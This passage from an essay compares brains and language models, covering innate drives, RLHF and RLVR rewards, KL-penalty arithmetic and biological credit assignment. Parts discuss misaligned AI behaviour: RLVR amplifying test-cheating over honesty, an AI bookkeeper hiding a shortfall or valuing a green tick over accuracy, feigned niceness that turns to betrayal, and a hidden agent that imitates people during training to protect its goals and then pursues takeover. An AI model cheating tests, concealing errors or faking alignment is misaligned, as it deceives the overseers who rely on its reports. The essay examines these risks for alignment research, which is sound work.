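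Byrnes also argues from the brain's wiring. The cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, which mix incoming signals in many combinations. He doubts that a genome of less than a gigabyte could specify every connection, so he thinks the wiring is random on a small scale. The cells that receive these random mixtures would then have to learn what to do with them. The genome seems to specify the steering subsystem in more detail. A study by Fei Chen and colleagues, reported in Asterisk, found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem.

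The computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly agrees that the cortex learns from scratch, and many researchers who build computer models of the brain assume it. Byrnes expects strong disagreement from evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who think evolution equipped the mind with specialised modules. Others think the cortex learns like an artificial network but starts with useful knowledge, which they call "evolutionary pretraining". Byrnes isn't sure which view most neuroscientists hold, because few of them ask the question in these terms.

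His confidence comes mainly from years of assuming that the cortex learns from scratch and finding satisfying explanations for many facts. This won't persuade a critic who finds the explanations less satisfying. He also argues that the cortex looks much the same everywhere, even though different areas handle vision, language and movement, and he can't make sense of this unless each area learns its job. But networks with the same design can start with different weights, so evolution could have given uniform areas different starting knowledge. The genome's small size limits how much knowledge evolution could have built in, but doesn't rule it out.

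If the critics are right, a newborn's cortex is more like a pretrained network than an untrained one. A brain at birth and a language model after pretraining would both have a prior, one from evolution and the other from text. Some human motives might also be present in the cortex's initial connections. If so, a language model's lack of a separate steering module wouldn't show that it has no equivalent of drives, since tendencies in its weights could serve the same function.

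The comparison with brain-like AGI would change less. Even if human brains work differently, the machine that Byrnes worries about would still get its motives from its programmers' reward function. If the critics are right, such a machine would be harder to build, because its makers would have to copy the cortex's learning algorithm and also find a substitute for the knowledge that evolution put there.

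### What language models have instead

A reward model in RLHF works somewhat like a Thought Assessor, because both learn to predict a judgement and extend it to new cases. The human judges take the place of the steering subsystem, and they understand the concepts involved. A developer can therefore ask people which of two answers is ruder, whereas evolution had to build a dislike of rudeness out of reactions to faces and voices. But the reward model learns to favour whatever the judges approve of, including wrong answers that look right to them.

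The checker in RLVR has more in common with the steering subsystem itself, because it is a fixed rule that responds to a narrow set of facts. Byrnes divides possible drives into three kinds. General intelligence probably requires some drives of the first kind, such as curiosity. The second kind, which includes sympathy and disgust, is typical of humans but not necessary for intelligence. The third kind is anything else a programmer might invent, like a drive to increase a company's bank balance. A reward for code that passes its tests is of this third kind, and no animal has ever had such a drive.

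A written constitution is a list of principles that a model is trained to follow. *Brain-inspired LLM alignment*, a proposal for making language models more like brains, describes how Anthropic uses a variant of this method to train its models' character. An AI assesses answers against traits described in plain words, and its assessments train a preference model. The text can refer directly to honesty or fairness, which a genome can't do. But the text can't score answers itself, so the model learns from another model's reading of the principles.

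| Signal | Where the standard comes from | What it responds to | When it normally acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innate drives | Evolution | Bodily states and simple cues, extended by learned predictors | Throughout life |
| RLHF reward model | People who compare answers | Whatever the judges notice in an answer | During training |
| RLVR checker | Whoever writes the test | Success on the test | During training |
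| Written constitution | The developer's principles, as an AI interprets them | Abstract qualities such as honesty | During training |

The biggest difference is in the last column. The joiner still felt boredom and hurt in her fourth week, and both continued to change her. A language model with fixed weights receives no rewards after release and keeps only the habits that earlier rewards produced. Continual learning that changes the weights narrows this difference, because a company that keeps training its model on users' reactions, as Cursor does, keeps the reward function running.

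A language model could be curious in practice without an innate drive for curiosity. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI will need such a drive, along with something like a newborn's inborn attention to faces and speech. But he thinks these drives matter mainly at the start, when the system doesn't yet know what is worth learning. For a language model, developers make that decision by choosing the training text. Later, Byrnes argues, a capable system can look for new information because it has learned that doing so helps.

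### How far can rewards change a pretrained model?

The differences between training rewards and innate drives would matter less if the rewards had little effect on a language model. Byrnes thinks their effect has been limited so far. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he describes post-training as favouring some pretrained patterns of behaviour over others, not as creating new ones. One of his reasons is that developers design RLHF to keep the model close to its pretrained state. They sometimes do this with a *KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty*, which penalises the model more the further its output probabilities move from those of the original model.

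We can calculate what the penalty permits. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the original model gives answer y, π(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the reward for that answer. Training with the penalty tries to maximise

Σ π(y)·r(y) − β · Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The first sum is the average reward, the second is the divergence from the original model, and β sets how much the divergence costs. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain. This means that r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every answer, from which it follows that

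π(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

Suppose the original model answers an awkward question evasively with probability 0.9 and frankly with probability 0.1. The evasive answer gets a reward of 0 and the frank one gets 1. If β is 1, the evasive answer keeps its weight of 0.9 and the frank one has a weight of 0.1 × e, or about 0.27, so the frank answer's share is 0.27 out of 1.17, about 23%. If β is 0.1, the frank answer's weight is 0.1 × e¹⁰, or about 2,200, and its share is over 99.9%.

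A third answer might have an original probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, which is Byrnes's guess at the chance that a network with random weights would produce a correct proof of a difficult theorem. Even if this answer earns a reward of 1 and β is 0.1, its probability after training is only about 10⁻⁴⁹. In practice, the model would never produce the answer, so training would never reward it.

So Byrnes is right that a reward of this kind can't create a behaviour from almost nothing, at least in one step. (The formula treats answers as unrelated, but in real training a partial success can make a fuller one more likely.) But "favouring" a behaviour can turn something the pretrained model did one time in ten into something it almost always does.

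The formula also supports one of Byrnes's worries about RLHF. He distinguishes lasting niceness from niceness that would turn to betrayal given the chance. Human judges can't tell them apart, so both get the same reward. In the formula, answers with equal rewards keep their original probability ratio whatever β is. Byrnes thinks the ratio starts out favourable, because people who are nice in ordinary text are seldom secretly plotting something.

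RLVR could change that ratio if cheating earns more reward. Suppose honest behaviour is initially 99 times as common as cheating, but cheating earns 0.1 more reward because it passes a few extra tests. With β at 0.1, the odds of cheating rise by a factor of about 2.7, so honest behaviour remains much more common. With β at 0.01, they rise by a factor of about 22,000, and cheating becomes over 200 times as common as honest behaviour.

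A lot therefore depends on how strong the penalty is, and developers don't always use one. ByteDance's DAPO, a 2025 recipe for training models to reason, omits it on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning will move far from its starting point anyway. Developers can also weaken the penalty by measuring divergence from a more recent version of the model. If they start each round of training from the result of the last and measure divergence only from there, ten rounds with β at 1 have the same effect as one round with β at 0.1. A model that keeps learning after release could go through many such rounds. Byrnes mentions another restraint. RLVR uses most of its computing power to generate attempts and makes relatively few changes to the weights. He adds that his description of post-training may stop being true if RLVR grows enough.

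### Would a model without drives be safer?

The neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins has argued that a cortex on its own has no goals. Byrnes, who shares much of Hawkins's view of the brain, paraphrases the argument by comparing such a cortex to a map on a table. A language model that has only been pretrained fits that description quite well. It will continue a ransom note as readily as a recipe, and Byrnes agrees that it imitates people without wanting to. It also has nothing like the cells that make a mouse attack, and no inborn fear of death or craving for status.

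Byrnes objects that nobody plans to build a cortex on its own, so what matters is how it behaves with a steering subsystem attached. The same applies to language models, because companies post-train the assistants they sell. His example of a dangerous drive is a reward for increasing a bank balance, which any programmer could write in an afternoon and which doesn't require the system to feel greedy. He thinks it would fail catastrophically once the system could borrow money or hack into the bank's website.

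A system without human drives would also lack the ones that restrain people. Byrnes reports that the few high-functioning sociopaths he has known well understood science, language and other people, and could carry out elaborate plans. He says they could also have answered quiz questions about honour and justice, but the answers didn't motivate them. He concludes that intelligence doesn't require the usual social instincts, and that AGI developers in a hurry will probably leave these instincts out because nobody yet knows how they work.

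Sociopaths are imperfect evidence about a mind with no human drives, because they have most of the usual ones, including some social instincts, according to Byrnes. They do show that someone can understand morality without caring about it. Understanding and behaviour may be harder to separate in a language model, because pretraining on human writing teaches it both to understand people and to write as they would, so it may pick up some of their restraint.

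The social instincts that language models lack are not all benign. If Byrnes's sketch is right, the circuit that makes us enjoy a friend's happiness also makes us enjoy an enemy's pain. Instinct leads virgin male mice to kill pups. A language model without these drives lacks some reasons to harm people and some reasons not to, and the balance depends on the rewards it gets instead. Hawkins's map is a fairly good comparison for a model with fixed weights and little reinforcement learning, but it becomes a worse one as developers train the model harder on tests that reward success by any means.

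### Building a steering subsystem for a language model

Byrnes wants researchers to find out how human social instincts work, so that programmers could build something similar into a brain-like AGI. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he gives examples of the kinds of algorithm researchers should look for, but doesn't claim the examples are complete or accurate. Asterisk suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts. It also warns that even a perfect understanding of how brains steer themselves might not show anyone how to steer a superintelligence.

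*Brain-inspired LLM alignment* proposes adding a steering subsystem to a language model. The model would generate several candidate thoughts, each about a sentence long. Extra network outputs, called heads, would score each thought for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, and a function written by people would combine these into an overall score. The thought with the highest overall score would join the model's context if that score was positive. If the thought was an attempt to act, the model would carry it out only if the score was very high.

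In the example of the bookkeeper with the missing £400, suppose the function adds the helpfulness score to twice the honesty score and subtracts 1.5. Hiding the gap under "sundries" scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for honesty, for a total of −0.4, so the system discards it. Searching for the error scores 0.6 and 0.9, for a total of 0.9. People could read this function and change it, which they can't do with a preference spread across billions of weights. But if the honesty head wrongly gave "sundries" 0.8, that plan would total 1.0 and the system would choose it. The more candidates the model generates, the more likely it is that one of them will score well because of a mistake like this.

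Under the proposal, the heads would be trained from early in pretraining on labels from other AI systems. The argument for starting early is that later fine-tuning can't confine a model to one reliable character, since users keep finding prompts that make it abandon the character its developers trained. This is a plausible explanation for such failures, but the proposal includes no experiment showing that earlier training would prevent them.

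The proposal also leaves out a feature of the brain that would matter if the model kept learning. In Byrnes's account, the steering subsystem keeps correcting the Thought Assessors throughout life, but the proposal's heads receive no corrections while the model is in use. If the model kept learning after release, it would form concepts that were absent from the heads' training, and nothing in the design would correct the heads when they scored those concepts wrongly.

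## Does it matter that language models learn by gradient descent?

Developers train language models by gradient descent, which moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Many neuroscientists doubt that the cortex adjusts its synapses, the connections between neurons, in the same way. But gradient descent only specifies which way the weights should move, and there is more than one way to find that direction. Language models find it with a procedure called *backpropagation*. A brain could change its synapses in roughly the same direction without using that procedure.

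### Backpropagation in a two-layer network

Suppose a network has one input, two hidden neurons called A and B, and one output. When the input is 1, the output should also be 1. The weights from the input to A and B are both 0.5. The weight from A to the output is 1, and the weight from B to the output is −0.6.

1. The input passes forward. A and B each have an activity of 0.5, so the output is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2.
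2. The output should have been 1, so the error is 0.8.
3. The error passes backward through the output weights. A receives 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, and B receives 0.8 × −0.6 = −0.48.
4. Each weight changes by the activity at its start, times the error signal at its end, times a learning rate of 0.1. The input weights become 0.58 for A and 0.452 for B. The output weights become 1.04 and −0.56.

On the next attempt, the output is about 0.35. A language model repeats the same calculation through many more layers.

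A and B were equally active but needed opposite corrections, because A raises the output and B lowers it. Their own activity doesn't show which correction each one needs. Neuroscientists call the problem of working out how each connection should change *credit assignment*. UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* compares synapses to ants that do their own jobs without knowing the colony's goal.

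### Why neuroscientists doubt that the cortex does this

To calculate B's signal of −0.48, backpropagation uses the weight from B to the output. A computer can look that number up. In a brain, the weight is the strength of a synapse at the far end of B's outgoing fibre, and the synapse carries signals only one way. A separate connection could bring the error back, but its strength would have to match the synapse's, at −0.6 before the first update, −0.56 after it, and so on for as long as the brain kept learning. It is hard to see how a brain would keep billions of these pairs matched.

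Timing is another difficulty. The computer finishes the forward pass and stores the activities before it sends errors back, but neurons send signals up and down the cortex all the time. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* points out that activity from higher layers could then interfere with how lower layers respond to the senses, and that lower layers could treat sensory information as information about errors.

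B's error signal is also negative, but a neuron can't have a negative firing rate. The brain would need a way to represent both negative and positive errors without confusing either with the neuron's ordinary activity.

These are good reasons to doubt that the cortex literally runs backpropagation. But they don't show that its synapses change in a very different direction from the one backpropagation would give, and theorists have proposed several ways to get a similar result with more biologically plausible mechanisms.

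### How else could a brain assign credit?

*Feedback alignment* drops the requirement for matching weights. Lillicrap and colleagues showed in 2016 that a network can learn even if errors return through fixed, random connections. Suppose the feedback weights in the example are 0.7 for A and 0.5 for B. A then receives an error signal of 0.56, and B receives one of 0.40, which has the wrong sign. The output still improves, but only to 0.28. B also becomes more active, and since output weights change in proportion to activity, B's output weight tends to rise over many examples until the feedback has the right sign. If brains work this way, feedback connections needn't mirror forward ones, and forward connections should gradually come to resemble the feedback. But the method has trouble with hard problems. Bartunov and colleagues (2018) found that it did far worse than backpropagation on ImageNet,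 a large collection of labelled photographs.

In *predictive coding*, each level of the cortex predicts the activity of the level below and receives back the error, which is the difference between the predicted and actual activity. Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, describe how the brain uses this error to revise its estimate of the world quickly and to change its synapses slowly. Every level has its own errors, so no error has to travel back through the whole network. The theory predicts that some neurons signal errors and that expected stimuli produce weaker responses. Researchers have found neurons in the visual and auditory cortex that seem to encode predictions or errors, and similar signals in the areas that monkeys use to recognise faces.

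Randall O'Reilly, who agrees with Byrnes that the cortex learns from scratch, doubts that the brain uses separate neurons for predictions and errors. He also objects that standard predictive coding sends only errors up to higher areas, although those areas clearly represent what an animal sees. In *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (2026), he proposes that the same neurons first represent a prediction and then, about a tenth of a second later, the outcome. The error is the change in their activity from prediction to outcome, so a synapse should strengthen when activity rises and weaken when it falls.

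O'Reilly reports a test of this prediction by Jang and colleagues, who stimulated pairs of connected neurons in a laboratory preparation for 200 milliseconds at a time. When the rate rose halfway through from 25 to 50 pulses a second, the synapse strengthened after ten repetitions. When the rate fell from 50 to 25, the synapse weakened. A constant rate of either 25 or 50 had no lasting effect. This is hard to explain by *Hebbian* learning, the idea that neurons which fire together wire together, because the constant high rate involved the most firing. The result shows that synapses can respond to change in the way O'Reilly's theory requires, but the neurons were not in a living animal and the experiment involved no learning task.

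Other theorists propose that a separate part of the neuron carries the error signal. In pyramidal neurons, the main neurons of the cortex, the *basal* dendrites are short branches near the cell body that receive mostly signals from the senses and lower areas. The *apical* dendrites reach towards the surface of the brain and receive mostly feedback from higher areas. In burst-based theories, this feedback changes how often the neuron fires in rapid bursts. More bursts than usual strengthen its active synapses and fewer weaken them, which solves the problem of negative errors. *Cell-type-specific cortical feedback coordinates hierarchical credit assignment* (2026) describes simulations in which networks using such a mechanism learned difficult image-recognition tasks and tasks with rewards. It also predicts that inhibitory neurons limit how many different error signals the feedback can carry.

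*Prospective configuration*, which Song and colleagues proposed in 2024, departs further from backpropagation. The network's activity first settles into the pattern it should have after learning, and the synapses then change to make that pattern permanent. In their example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day its ear is injured, so it hears nothing but still smells the salmon. Backpropagation would weaken connections that the two expectations share, so the bear would also expect salmon less. Under prospective configuration, the activity settles on "salmon but no sound" before any synapse changes, and other connections compensate to preserve the expectation of salmon. The theory therefore predicts that learning one thing disturbs others less than it does under backpropagation. In simulations, it reproduced some results from experiments on people and rats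 that backpropagation did not.

### What experiments on living brains have found

Bredenberg and Savin (2023), in *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity*, describe an "explosion" of theoretical work of this kind, with relatively limited experimental confirmation. Two recent experiments on mice come closer than most to observing the brain's learning rules directly.

In *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025) followed individual synapses in the motor cortex while mice learned to press a lever after a sound to get water. Sensors in the neurons lit up when a synapse or the whole cell was active, so the researchers could see each synapse's activity before it grew stronger. Basal synapses tended to strengthen if they had been active when the neuron fired, as Hebbian learning predicts.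 Apical synapses tended to strengthen if they had been active at the same time as their neighbours, whether or not the neuron fired. When they stopped the neurons from firing, basal synapses strengthened less and apical synapses were unaffected.

A single neuron therefore follows at least two learning rules, whereas developers normally apply one rule to every weight in a network. The two kinds of dendrite also differed in an earlier experiment by Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022), *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity*. After mice learned to fear a sound, it produced stronger responses in the apical dendrites of their auditory neurons but not in the basal ones.

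Neither experiment shows whether the changes together resemble gradient descent. A synapse that responds to its neighbours could be responding to an error signal that reaches all of them, or to something unrelated. In *Your brain doesn't learn the way we thought*, Wright and Komiyama (2025) say they don't know exactly why or how different synapses use different rules.

Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, looked for the error signals directly. The usual obstacle is that nobody knows whether a particular neuron helps or hinders a particular skill, so nobody knows what correction it ought to receive. The researchers got round this by inventing a task in which they decided what each neuron did:

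1. They chose eight or ten pyramidal neurons in each mouse, and a random number generator divided them into two equal groups.
2. Activity in the "plus" group turned a striped pattern on a screen towards horizontal, and activity in the "minus" group turned it away.
3. A mouse that got the pattern to horizontal within 28 seconds received sugar water. The researchers set the target so that the neurons' ordinary activity would reach it about half the time.
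4. As the mice learned, a microscope recorded activity in the trunk of each neuron's apical dendrite, both close to the cell body and further up. The researchers took the difference between the two as a measure of the extra signal arriving at the dendrite.

All six mice improved. The plus and minus neurons were like A and B in the small network, since they had to do opposite things for the mouse to succeed. They also received opposite signals. When the pattern was turning the right way, dendritic signals were relatively strong in the plus neurons and weak in the minus neurons, and this reversed when it was turning the wrong way. All six mice showed this difference in signals.

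The signals were faint. A computer program using only the dendritic measurements could distinguish rewarded trials from unrewarded ones 63% of the time, and could predict success before the outcome 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. But the signals seemed to matter for learning. When the researchers used light in a second set of mice to switch on inhibitory neurons that quieten the apical dendrites, the opposite signals disappeared and learning was disrupted.

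The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that the cortex learns only from a general signal of success or failure. A general signal such as dopamine reaches large groups of neurons at once, so it can't give the plus and minus neurons different feedback. In the McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*, Mark Harnett, who led the research, says that learning from such signals works but is inefficient.

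The experiment by Francioni and colleagues is weaker evidence for backpropagation. The dendritic signals followed changes in the error, whereas backpropagation sends back the error itself. The researchers also don't know where the signals come from, whether they pass from layer to layer, or whether they change synapses instead of just guiding activity from moment to moment. Switching on the inhibitory neurons also removes whatever else the apical dendrites do, so the missing error signals may not have caused the failure to learn.

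### Must every successful rule follow the gradient?

Richards and Kording argued in 2023 that much of this dispute is beside the point, because any rule that reliably improves performance through small changes must correlate with the gradient. If g is the direction in which the error falls fastest and Δw is the change in all the weights, a small step reduces the error by approximately

‖g‖ × ‖Δw‖ × cos θ

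where θ is the angle between them. The error falls only if the cosine is positive, which means that the step points at least partly downhill. A rule that improved performance time after time without correlating with the gradient would be a contradiction.

In the small network, the weight changes under feedback alignment have a cosine similarity of 0.59 with those under backpropagation, even though B's correction has the wrong sign.

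Predictive coding matches backpropagation more closely. Proofs relating the two usually use a version of predictive coding that holds the final output at the correct value, here 1. The activities of A and B then shift to minimize the sum of the squared mismatches at both levels. The remaining error at the output is 0.8/(1 + 1² + 0.6²), or about 0.34. The errors at A and B are 0.34 and −0.20, which are in the same ratio as backpropagation's 0.8 and −0.48. The methods differ in how they change the output weights. A's activity has risen to 0.84 and B's has fallen to 0.30, so A's output weight changes almost three times as much as B's, whereas under backpropagation they change equally. Across all the weights, the cosine between the two methods' changes is 0.96.

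If the correct output had been 0.21 instead of 1, the activities would hardly have moved and the two methods would have agreed almost exactly. The proofs need this kind of condition, and Rao and colleagues report that predictive coding's weight changes converge to those of backpropagation "under specific assumptions". When errors are large and activity has time to settle, the same kind of network behaves more like prospective configuration. How closely predictive coding matches backpropagation therefore depends on how strongly errors affect activity.

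O'Reilly goes further than Richards and Kording. He argues that a theory of the cortex must approximate backpropagation specifically, because no other learning method has been shown to produce anything like human-level intelligence ("nothing else even comes close"). This is a fair description of the record in AI, but engineers have spent far more effort and money on backpropagation than on its rivals, and have had computer chips that suit it. The human brain is also the best example of human-level intelligence, so we can't safely assume that it uses a method engineers have already found.

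The argument about correlation is sound, but it shows less than it seems to, because half of all possible directions have a positive cosine with the gradient. In a network with a million weights, a random change that points downhill typically has a cosine of about 0.001, so two learning rules could both "follow the gradient" and differ enormously in how closely they follow it.

According to *Optimal plasticity for memory maintenance during ongoing synaptic change*, the best step size is proportional to the cosine and to the steepness of the slope, and inversely proportional to how sharply the slope curves upwards. Beyond that size the benefit shrinks, and a step more than about twice as long increases the error. If the curvature is the same, a rule with a cosine of 0.59 should therefore take steps 59% as long as those of a perfectly aligned rule, and each step reduces the error only about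 35% as much.

Gradient descent can also predict how learning changes a brain without describing the mechanism behind the change. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* successfully used it to model how a visual area in monkeys changed after training with objects. The paper warns that biological learning may use a different mechanism. If the brain is good at improving its performance, whatever method it uses, its changes should roughly resemble the ones that would improve performance most.

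### What a different rule could still change

A person can remember a new face after one meeting, whereas gradient descent usually changes a model through many small steps. Some synapses in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, seem able to learn from a single experience. *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* describes how a single long electrical event in a neuron's dendrites can strengthen inputs active within seconds of it. O'Reilly cites evidence that such changes are often temporary, so they may hold information while other regions learn it more slowly.

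The brain's learning rules are not the only reason it learns efficiently. An adult who learns a new face already knows a great deal about faces, and a pretrained language model can also use a new fact immediately if the fact is in its context. It is hard to tell how much a learning rule affects the number of examples a system needs, because architecture and earlier learning also affect that number.

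Learning rules also affect how much new learning damages earlier learning. Gradient descent on a new task changes whatever weights would help with that task, including weights that older skills depend on. *Branch-specific dendritic Ca2+ spikes cause persistent synaptic plasticity* (Cichon and Gan, 2015) found that different movement tasks activated different apical branches of the same neurons in mice. When two tasks used the same branch, learning one weakened synapses that the other had strengthened. *Beyond gradients* (Scott and Frank, 2024) presents a method for artificial networks that separately controls which inputs drive a change and which neurons take part in it. The journal eLife's assessment calls the evidence "solid" that this method works better than online gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example.

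Most problems have many solutions, and different learning rules may find different ones. In the experiment with the striped patterns, a mouse could succeed by raising activity in the plus neurons, lowering it in the minus neurons, or both. The mice mostly kept activity steady in the plus neurons and lowered it in the minus neurons. Francioni and colleagues note that this solution saves energy. Gradient descent on the score would also have raised activity in the plus neurons, unless something penalised activity. *Evolution of neural activity in circuits bridging sensory and abstract knowledge* reports theoretical work in which different biologically plausible rules produced qualitatively different learning trajectories. It does not settle whether the rules also lead to different final representations.

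### Do similar representations mean that the rule matters little?

If brains and language models represent the world in the same way despite learning differently, that would suggest the learning rule has little effect on the result. Some evidence points in this direction. In *The neural architecture of language*, Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) tested 43 language models on brain recordings from people who were reading or listening. For each model, they fitted a simple formula that predicts brain activity from the model's internal activity on the same sentences, then tested the formula on new sentences. In one set of brain scans, the best models predicted almost all of the activity that any model could have, given the noise in the recordings. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to be better at predicting brain activity.

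*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the same recordings and found that much of this fit had simpler causes. Brain activity changes slowly, so a scan closely resembles the scans just before and after it. The earlier analysis had randomly split scans between fitting and testing, which put neighbouring scans in both sets. With this split, a feature that recorded only how close together scans were in time predicted brain activity better than the language models did. When the researchers kept neighbouring scans in the same set, sentence length, sentence position in the passage and the meanings of individual words accounted for most of what the models had predicted in the main set of scans. Untrained models, whose weights were still random, predicted no brain activity beyond what sentence length and position already predicted.

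Even after their criticism, a small part of the fit does seem to depend on context and sentence structure. But even a perfect fit would be little evidence about the learning rule, because the readers and the models were processing the same sentences, and any system that handles language well has to distinguish nouns from verbs and "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". The results are compatible with the rule mattering very little, or mattering a lot for things the scans don't measure.

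In 2026 Gurnee and colleagues claimed to have found a structure in a language model that resembles a global workspace. According to global workspace theory, an influential account of consciousness, the brain has many specialised processes that work separately, and a small amount of information at a time becomes available to all of them. If the claim is correct, gradient descent can produce a form of organisation that some neuroscientists attribute to the brain, without anyone designing it in. This would count against the view that a different learning rule must lead to a completely different kind of mind.

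Having a workspace wouldn't show that the model has human motives. A workspace affects which information a system can use for many purposes, but it doesn't supply those purposes. In Byrnes's account, a system's knowledge is in its world model, while its preferences depend on its value function. An honest bookkeeper and a thief can represent a missing £400 in exactly the same way, but only the bookkeeper will report it. The comparisons with brain scans tested how well models match people's responses to sentences, which depends mostly on knowledge. They didn't test what the models or people would do to get what they want.

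### Could the learning rule change what a system wants?

Byrnes's predictions don't depend on a particular learning rule, so gradient descent can put language models outside his analysis only if it leads them to learn different goals.

A learning rule can affect goals in a simple case. Suppose the AI bookkeeper values a report according to two features, whether the figures are accurate and whether the software has given it a green tick. In training, every report has both features and earns a reward of 1, or has neither and earns 0. Any pair of weights that adds up to 1 predicts these rewards perfectly. Gradient descent that starts from zero gives each feature a weight of 0.5, because both weights always receive the same correction. A rule that changes the accuracy weight four times as fast gives accuracy a weight of 0.8 and the tick 0.2. A bookkeeper trained by gradient descent would then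 value a false report with a green tick at 0.5, while one trained by the other rule would value it at 0.2.

But gradient descent doesn't always divide the credit equally. If the network represents the tick with an activity of 2 instead of 1, perhaps because the tick is easier to detect, gradient descent attributes 0.8 of the value to the tick and 0.2 to accuracy, so the false report is worth 0.8. Two systems that both use gradient descent can therefore differ as much as two systems that use different rules. What a system comes to value depends on its training data, starting weights and network design as well as its learning rule.

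The learning rule matters less once rewards distinguish accurate reports from reports with green ticks. If the owner rejects a few false reports that have green ticks, every rule that learns to predict her answers will shift value from the tick to accuracy. A better rule doesn't help if the reward is wrong. If the owner is satisfied with accounts that hide £400 under "sundries", any rule that predicts her satisfaction will raise the value of hiding the money, and a more efficient rule will do so sooner.

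The experiments on learning rules described above measured accuracy, speed, forgetting and neural activity, but none compared the goals that different rules produce. A direct test could train identical networks by backpropagation and by predictive coding on reports where accuracy and ticks always go together, then test them on reports that have only one of the two. Each rule would need many runs from different starting weights to show whether results differ more between rules than between runs of the same rule. Without such evidence, the use of gradient descent is no reason to expect a language model's goals to be safer or more dangerous than those of a brain-like AGI.

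The speed of learning could matter for safety even if the goals were the same. If a brain-like AGI could change permanently after a single event, as some hippocampal synapses seem to, its makers could not test the changed system before it acted. Cursor's engineers can test each new version of Composer first, but only because of how they schedule the training. Gradient descent can also update a model after every example, and a company that did this could not test each version before it acted.

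## How much does learning from human text set a language model apart from a brain?

People read too, and a brain-like AGI could read every text that a language model learns from, so access to human writing doesn't set a language model apart from either. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes says the difference is that pretraining turns what a language model observes in the text directly into what it does. He thinks this explains most of what language models can do and why they mostly behave decently.

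### How reading turns into writing

When a language model learns to predict what people write, the same change to its weights makes it more likely to write those things itself. Suppose a training text contains the sentence "The queue moved slowly". After "The queue moved", the network gives "slowly" a probability of 0.10, and gradient descent adjusts the weights so that next time the probability is 0.11. When someone later uses the model to write, a program picks each token at random, weighted by these same probabilities, so the model is now slightly more likely to write "slowly" after those words.

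A person who hears the sentence gets a little better at predicting sounds. To say it herself, she has to send commands to the muscles of her larynx, tongue and lips. Byrnes sees no straightforward way to translate predictions about sounds into these commands.

People imitate each other, but Byrnes thinks they do it because they want to, consciously or not, and that this desire comes from the brain's rewards. You are more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does. A model that has only been pretrained makes no such distinction and reproduces whatever usually follows in texts like the one it is given.

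Byrnes sees a sign of this in the word "hallucination", which people use when a model makes up a book title. Critics prefer "confabulation", the term for unknowingly filling gaps in memory with invented details. Byrnes thinks "hallucination" suits a pretrained model quite well, because the model's output is in effect its guess at the text it will see next.

### What the ice-cream queue teaches

In Byrnes's example, you see a man called Ahmed standing in a queue. You learn that he wants ice cream, that people who stand there get some after a few minutes, and that nobody minds. These facts give you a reason to join the queue only if you already like ice cream.

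This describes an observer without social instincts. Most people would pick up more than facts, because they are inclined to fit in and care how others are doing. They might feel sorry for Ahmed if he looked sad, or decide that the queue was for losers. Byrnes thinks these reactions come so naturally that people mistake them for part of observation. Understanding what someone wants doesn't produce these reactions, since hunters and soldiers also think hard about what their targets want.

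A brain-like AGI without social drives would learn from novels how kind people talk and when kindness is useful, but reading them wouldn't make it any kinder.

If a pretrained language model continues a story in which the narrator reaches the ice-cream van and finds Ahmed ahead of her, the narrator will probably wait her turn, because people in such stories usually do. The model doesn't need a taste for ice cream or a sense of fairness to write this. In Byrnes's account, human-like desires, habits and beliefs "come along for the ride", because they underlie the behaviour that the model copies. He therefore thinks that someone who sees a language model being kind can conclude, much as they would about a kind person, that there is probably no ruthless scheme behind it. He thinks the same conclusion about a brain-like AGI would be badly wrong.

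### The case that imitators are safe

Cohen and Hutter argue more generally, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, that an AI that seized control and allowed human extinction would be a terrible imitation of a person. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they did. Training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, so a highly advanced imitator should be less likely to do this than a weaker one.

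Several of the objections that Cohen and Hutter consider involve something goal-directed forming inside the imitator:

- *To imitate people who plan, the model must contain a planner, which could start planning for itself.* They reply that human planning is a bit lazy and rarely involves taking over the world. A planner inside the model also only produces a plan, and nothing carries the plan out. A model that works out how a character would rob a bank has not robbed one.
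- *"Do this as well as possible" is a simpler rule than "do this as a person would", so the model may learn the simpler rule.* They reply that the model has to fit all its data, and that even very thorough human work is easy to tell apart from the work of something that first takes over the world to be sure of success.
- *A hidden agent could imitate people during training to protect its own goals, and pursue those goals after release.* They reply that such an agent's only useful job during training would be to approve the output of whatever part does the imitating. "A rock could do that." Gradient descent would tend to replace the agent with something more useful. They admit that this is not a knockdown argument.

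These replies are fairly persuasive about a pure imitator in familiar situations. But no person has ever had ten thousand copies of herself working day and night. Human writing offers little guidance on what a decent person would do in that position, so an imitator would have to extrapolate. The argument also concerns only extinction, and doesn't rule out lesser harms such as fraud by a model that accurately imitates a fraudster.

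Cohen and Hutter don't extend their reassurance to reinforcement learners, which choose actions for the reward those actions bring. So it applies to a language model only to the extent that imitation still determines what the model does.

### Villains, and predictors that aren't people

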